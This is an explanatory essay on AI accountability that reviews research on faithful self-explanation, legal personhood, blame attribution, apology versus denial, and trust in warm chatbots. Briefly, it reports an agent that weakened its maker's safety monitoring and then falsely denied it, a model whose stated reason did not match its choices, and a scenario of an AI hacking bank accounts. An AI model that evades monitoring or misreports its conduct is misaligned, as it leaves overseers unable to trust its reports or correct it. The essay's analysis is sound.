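Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations are at least informative. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked each model to explain its answer. A second model then predicted how the first would answer a slightly different question, for instance about an older patient. It did this once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the second model's errors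 that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor was right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The models' own explanations were more useful than ones written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

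But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it made the car swerve into the men.

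Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, asked when accurate self-description appears. Extending a 2025 study by Plunkett and others, they trained a model to make choices for 100 invented characters with hidden preferences. One character, for example, might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and a little about its price. The model learned from examples of choices and never saw the preferences stated. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how much weight each feature had.

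| Stage of training | Correlation between its choices and the intended preferences | Correlation between its choices and its description of them |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model had therefore learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but did not become accurate about themselves in the same way. Because a model's description could be right by coincidence, Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of the model that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for describing, to see whether accurate descriptions came from the process that made the choices. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the average similarity was 0.34 in accurate models and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. This might eventually let investigators judge a model's honesty about itself without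 trusting its words, although so far it has worked only in a narrow experiment.

Training can also help. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain itself can describe its own behaviour better than its training explanations do. But none of these experiments involved a model that had a reason to hide its behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

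Courts hear people accused of wrongdoing even though they too sometimes lie, but a witness who lies can face consequences. Sparrow and colleagues argue that if machines cannot be responsible for their claims, this limits when people can treat their output as a reason to believe something. A tribunal should therefore treat an AI's explanation as a lead to investigate. If the benefits agent gave undeclared income as its reason for stopping a payment, investigators could check its logs, remove the income from a copy of the file and see whether the agent still stopped the payment.

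### Legal personhood and insured funds

The law could make an AI system liable without deciding whether it is a moral agent. Companies are legal persons, so they can own property and pay damages whether or not they feel anything. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. These "electronic persons" would be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. An EU advisory body, the European Economic and Social Committee, objected that manufacturers would have less reason to prevent harm if the robots bore the liability. The Commission never proposed the new status.

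The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that American law might already come close to allowing an AI system itself to be held accountable, because someone could set up a limited liability company, make it follow the system's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Another scholar, Matthew Scherer, doubted that a company with no members would be viable, but agreed that an AI could effectively control a limited liability company.

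Personhood would let victims sue the AI, but they could collect only what it owned. Suppose the benefits agent has a fund of $1 million and wrongly stops payments to 4,950 honest claimants, who lose $500 each. Their losses total $2,475,000, so the fund would cover about 40%. If the agent were the only party they could sue, the claimants would bear the rest. The firm would also have an incentive to keep the fund small.

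Insurance can help victims without making AI systems legal persons. Most countries require drivers to have insurance, and a similar rule could require whoever deploys an AI agent to insure it. Careful deployers would pay less if premiums rose after each claim. An industry-funded scheme could compensate victims who can't find the deployer, as existing schemes do for people injured by untraced drivers. Legal personhood adds most to these measures when an agent has its own assets and no identifiable owner. Maritime law offers a precedent, since a court can seize a ship to pay a claim against it even when the owner is out of the court's reach.

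### Would the developer owe less?

If an AI system were accountable, its developer would usually owe just as much. An employer has to pay for an employee's negligence even though the employee is accountable too. Payments from the AI system's fund would reduce what the victim could still claim, because she shouldn't be compensated twice for the same loss. If the fund paid $200 of a $500 loss, the developer could still owe the other $300.

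Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between liability for what one has done, a duty of care for a task, and the obligation to justify one's conduct. An accountable AI agent might take on all three for its own decisions, but the firm would keep all three for the firm's decisions. The firm would still have to justify the training it chose, the tests it ran and the customers it sold to. The agent could not do this on the firm's behalf, and may not know the facts.

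A developer might be less to blame if a capable, well-tested agent broke a norm that it had reliably kept, just as parents are less to blame for what their children do as the children grow up. But a developer is responsible for much more than a parent is, because it designs the agent's character, sells thousands of copies of it and decides when it is ready to work.

An agent with strong commitments might also need less supervision. On Fleig-Goldstein's account, people must monitor AI systems because the systems can't reliably correct themselves, so the duty to monitor could weaken as systems get better at correcting themselves. The firm would then need good evidence that the agent had improved enough. If the firm wrongly told the agency that nobody had to check the agent's decisions any more, the firm would be accountable for that advice.

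## How do people divide trust and blame between an AI and its maker?

Many people are willing to blame an AI system for a harm, whether or not philosophers think it can be accountable. Researchers have tested how much people blame the AI and the company behind it, and what makes people trust either one. The results describe people's judgments but don't show whether those judgments are right. Even if most people blamed the official in the benefits case, she could still be innocent. But jurors, customers and voters help decide who has to answer for a harm in practice, so their judgments may affect whether a company escapes blame.

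### Trust in ability and trust in benevolence

In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 270 American Reddit users to read a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant displayed beside it. They randomly varied whether the assistant had one function (a summary) or three (a summary, topic tags and a fact-check), and whether it gave a short rationale for its output. Participants then rated how intelligent and humanlike the assistant seemed, and how much they trusted its ability, integrity and benevolence.

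Neither the extra functions nor the rationale had a reliable effect on any kind of trust, but the trust ratings were correlated with each other.

| | Trust in ability | Trust in integrity | Trust in benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 0.651 | 0.493 | 0.364 |
| Perceived human likeness | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.335 |

Each figure estimates how many standard deviations higher a kind of trust was among people who rated the assistant one standard deviation higher on that row's quality, with the other quality held constant. The two smallest figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. So people who found the assistant more humanlike tended to think it had their interests in mind, but not that it was better at its job.

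These results show only associations. Participants gave all the ratings in one survey, and believing that the assistant meant well might have made it seem more humanlike. They also saw it only once, with prepared output, and most did not find it very humanlike (the average was 2.6 out of 7). A causal link does have some experimental support. Mao and colleagues report that *Tricking into Trusting?* (Krämer, Lamia and colleagues, 2025) varied a social cue in an interface and found an effect specific to benevolence.

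### When trust in a company carries over to its AI

People who trust a company may also trust its AI, but this depends on who seems to control the system. Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping (2024), in *Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator*, ran four randomised experiments on this. Trust in the creator carried over to the AI more strongly when the creator could steer it, and less when users could steer it or when it was more autonomous.

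INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes a similar theory, in which trust depends more on the designer when an AI seems to have little agency. People also feel more betrayed when an AI that seems to have more agency fails them.

This is a fairly sensible way to reason about reliability, because a company's good record is stronger evidence about a system if the company controls what the system does. In the benefits case, the firm's reputation would be weaker evidence about the model if the agency had chosen its own threshold for flagging claims. But it would be a mistake to reason about accountability the same way, because the firm would still have had a duty to test its model, however many settings it let the agency change.

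### Does greater autonomy move blame off the company?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants considered a scenario where an AI hacks into bank accounts. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not require blaming another less.

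The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied the AI's autonomy. When the user told the AI to hack the bank, participants gave the user an average blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to hack the bank, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well made almost no further difference.

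The fourth experiment, with 159 people, added a developer to the story.

| Average blame | User ordered the hack | User only asked for money |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

When the AI was more autonomous, people blamed the user less and the AI more, but their blame of the developer barely changed. However, the developer's conduct also differed between the two stories. In the first, the developer knew from its tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the second, the developer had not tested the AI properly. The developer was at fault both times, so the experiment does not show whether people would blame a careful developer for what an autonomous AI did.

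Adding the developer also reduced blame for the user who had only asked for money, from 50 to 36, even though the new story said he had left the AI unsupervised. Blame for the AI did not change significantly. People seemed to divide blame among the humans more readily than between the humans and the AI.

When a person and an AI work as a team, however, people may hold the person more responsible for a mistake than if both teammates were human. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, ran four experiments with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a mistake by a two-member lending team at a bank, such as discriminating against applicants, without learning which member had caused it. They rated a human employee 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human.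 This happened even when they imagined being the employee.

Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, and this statistically explained the effect, whereas their views about whether it had a mind did not. The two sets of results are compatible, because Carro and Lagnado's AI chose the crime by itself, while this one worked within a team that people assumed a human controlled. (Nyilasy and colleagues had not registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to rule out selective analysis.)

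The official in the benefits case might therefore attract extra blame from the public just because she worked with a model. That blame would not be evidence against her, because the stories about the bank gave participants no reason to think the human had made the mistake.

Other research is mixed on whether people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites one experiment in which people held a self-driving car less responsible for a crash than a human driver, and another in which they judged automation and its designers more harshly for an equally severe crash. Blame seems to depend on the details of the scenario, so a single percentage probably won't apply to every AI system.

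### Does a humanlike AI take blame for its maker?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that Véliz's worry about scapegoats may apply especially to AI that seems human. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether describing an AI as humanlike shifts blame from the company to the AI.

In Joo's first study, 180 people read about incidents such as a photo service labelling Black people as gorillas, and divided the responsibility among four parties. On average they gave the programmer 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and the AI 8%. People who thought the AI had more of a mind blamed it more and the company less.

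The other two studies varied the description of the AI. In one, 101 people read about a system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Half also read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and was a fun-loving guitar player. This description raised the AI's average share of responsibility from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%.

That is weak evidence of scapegoating because the shares had to add up to 100%, so any increase for the AI had to come from someone else. The reduction for the company was also only just significant (p = 0.045) on a test for change in one direction, and would not have been on the usual two-sided test. In the remaining study, 163 people rated each party's blame separately from 1 to 7. A humanlike description again increased blame for the AI, from 2.4 to 3.0. But the company's score was also slightly higher, at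 6.0 instead of 5.6, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Describing an AI in humanlike terms can lead people to put some blame on it, but this probably doesn't protect the company. Even the AI called "Tony" received less than half as much blame as the company that paid for it.

### Where blame goes when jurors cannot blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied what jurors do with the blame they would give an AI system if the law treated it as a person. They asked 199 American adults to act as mock jurors in two of four cases. In one case, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI, then divided it again after learning that they could not blame the AI.

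About 36% of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript but revised it in very different ways.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's revised answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's revised answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
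| Third juror's revised answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all the AI's blame to the deployer. The second multiplied each of the other parties' shares by 100/85, which kept them in proportion. The third blamed the deployer less than before and the victim much more. If the author had lost $100,000 and the law reduced her compensation in proportion to her fault, the third juror's change would cost her $15,000.

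Jurors had given the AI some blame in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Much of this was rescaling, as with the second juror, but in 27% of the judgments that could be rescaled, the victim or the user received more than their proportional share.

Real juries might behave differently, since they hear evidence and deliberate together. Every participant had to remove the AI, so there was no comparison group to show how many would have changed their answers anyway. The experiment also presented the company behind the AI as a single deployer, so it can't show how jurors would divide blame between a developer and its customer.

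Nguyen and colleagues also found that jurors' blame for the AI was at most weakly related to how humanlike they considered the AI systems they used in daily life. The correlations were 0.12 for abilities such as planning and 0.11 for feelings such as pain, and neither differed reliably from zero. This is compatible with Joo's result, because Joo changed the description of the system that people were judging.

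Some jurors then learned about rules under which a small change in fault greatly changes compensation, such as one that gives victims nothing if they are at least half to blame. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed such a threshold afterwards. In one of them, the juror reduced the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave essentially the same explanation as before.

Nguyen and colleagues propose letting a victim recover the whole award from any careless deployer or user who shares the fault. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money, but not when they shift it to the victim. The experiment can show that jurors shift blame in these ways, but whether the deployer should absorb the AI's share depends on other arguments, such as the comparison with an employer who must pay for an employee's negligence.

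### Should a company apologise or deny it?

An organisation that wants to regain trust after a failure can admit fault or dispute it. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) ran two studies of people facing an accusation. Apologies restored more trust than denials after failures of competence, but less after failures of integrity.

Their explanation is that people weigh good and bad behaviour differently when judging competence and integrity. One home run shows that a baseball player can hit them, and later misses don't erase that. But people regard someone who embezzles once as an embezzler, even after years of honesty. An apology admits guilt and signals that the person will do better. After a mistake of competence, the admission does little damage because skilled people have bad days. After a breach of integrity, it can be close to proof of bad character,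 whereas a denial leaves some room for doubt.

Silence is a poor alternative to an apology or a denial. In *Silence Speaks Volumes*, Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) predicted that it would combine the weaknesses of both. Like an apology, it fails to dispel suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign of improvement. Two laboratory studies, with participants from two countries, supported their prediction.

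None of this justifies a false denial. A guilty firm that denies misconduct may keep more trust for a while, but it deceives the people it has wronged. It also takes a risk. Kim and colleagues found that when evidence of guilt appeared later, trust recovered better if the accused had apologised.

Tests with machines have mostly involved robots, and denial has done worse in them than the original finding would suggest. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, compared apology, denial and compensation. Failures of competence mainly damaged trust in the robot's performance, and failures of integrity did more damage to moral trust. But denial made people more uncomfortable than the other responses did after both kinds of failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites experiments in which an apology that accepted blame restored more trust than a denial did, and denial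 was sometimes worse than no attempt at repair.

In an online experiment on robots' technical failures, with 743 observations, Zhang (2021) found that the line between competence and integrity was less clear for robots than for humans. If a robot breaks a rule, people may suspect a software fault before they suspect dishonesty. If the robot then denies breaking the rule, the denial could look like a second fault.

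*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) concludes from earlier research that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective ways for a robot to regain trust after a failure, but that a robot that promises to improve and then fails again loses more trust than one that said nothing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with repeated failures in which no response fully restored trust in a robot's integrity, and another in which the most effective explanation blamed outside factors. This is worrying because a company could train its AI to offer whichever excuse works best, whether or not it is true.

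These robots spoke on their own behalf, so we can learn little from the experiments about how people respond when a company apologises for its AI. A victim may still want to hear from the company, since only the company can pay her or change how it tests its products.

### Can a friendly manner create unearned trust?

The evidence supports measuring trust in competence and trust in goodwill separately, but not assuming that they are independent. In Mao and colleagues' survey, trust in ability, integrity and benevolence overlapped but remained distinct. Ability and integrity were the closest pair, scoring 0.68 on a measure of overlap where 0.90 is a common warning sign that two scales measure the same thing. Respondents who saw an assistant as more intelligent also tended to rate it higher on all three, so an impressive answer may make an assistant seem kinder as well as more capable. The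 survey measured impressions, so a high benevolence score does not show that the AI or its maker cares about anyone.

People who depend on benefits could be especially exposed to this problem. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had been refused American food aid at least once. After trying an AI assistant, participants expected that people would ask it questions more freely than they would ask a caseworker, and would feel less watched. Ten interviews can't show how common this view is. Jo and colleagues warn that such comfort may come from trusting the system too much, and found that people often preferred AI or caseworkers without clear evidence.

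Suppose the benefits agency gives its chatbot a warmer tone and changes nothing else. The claimant now feels the chatbot is on her side and mentions that her sister sometimes helps with the rent. The chatbot passes this on to the agency, which treats the help as undeclared income. The new tone has made her more willing to confide in the chatbot without making it any safer to do so.

A friendly manner might help an anxious person finish a difficult form, so it is not always a trick. It also does not always work. In Joo's study with separate ratings, giving the AI a name, hobbies and a dog did not make people like or trust it more, but they had just read about its misconduct. Still, if a firm chooses a manner because it makes people feel cared for, it invites them to rely on that care. Baier takes from Scanlon the principle that one should not carelessly raise false expectations. By that principle,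 the firm owes these people more protection than it would if its chatbot had been impersonal.

The firm could test the effect of tone by giving some claimants a plain version of the chatbot and others a warm one, with the same rules and decisions behind both. If only the warm version scored well for benevolence, the score would reflect the writing style rather than how well the firm treats claimants. It would be better evidence of goodwill if the chatbot warned the claimant, before she mentioned her sister, that the agency could use her answers to stop her payments.
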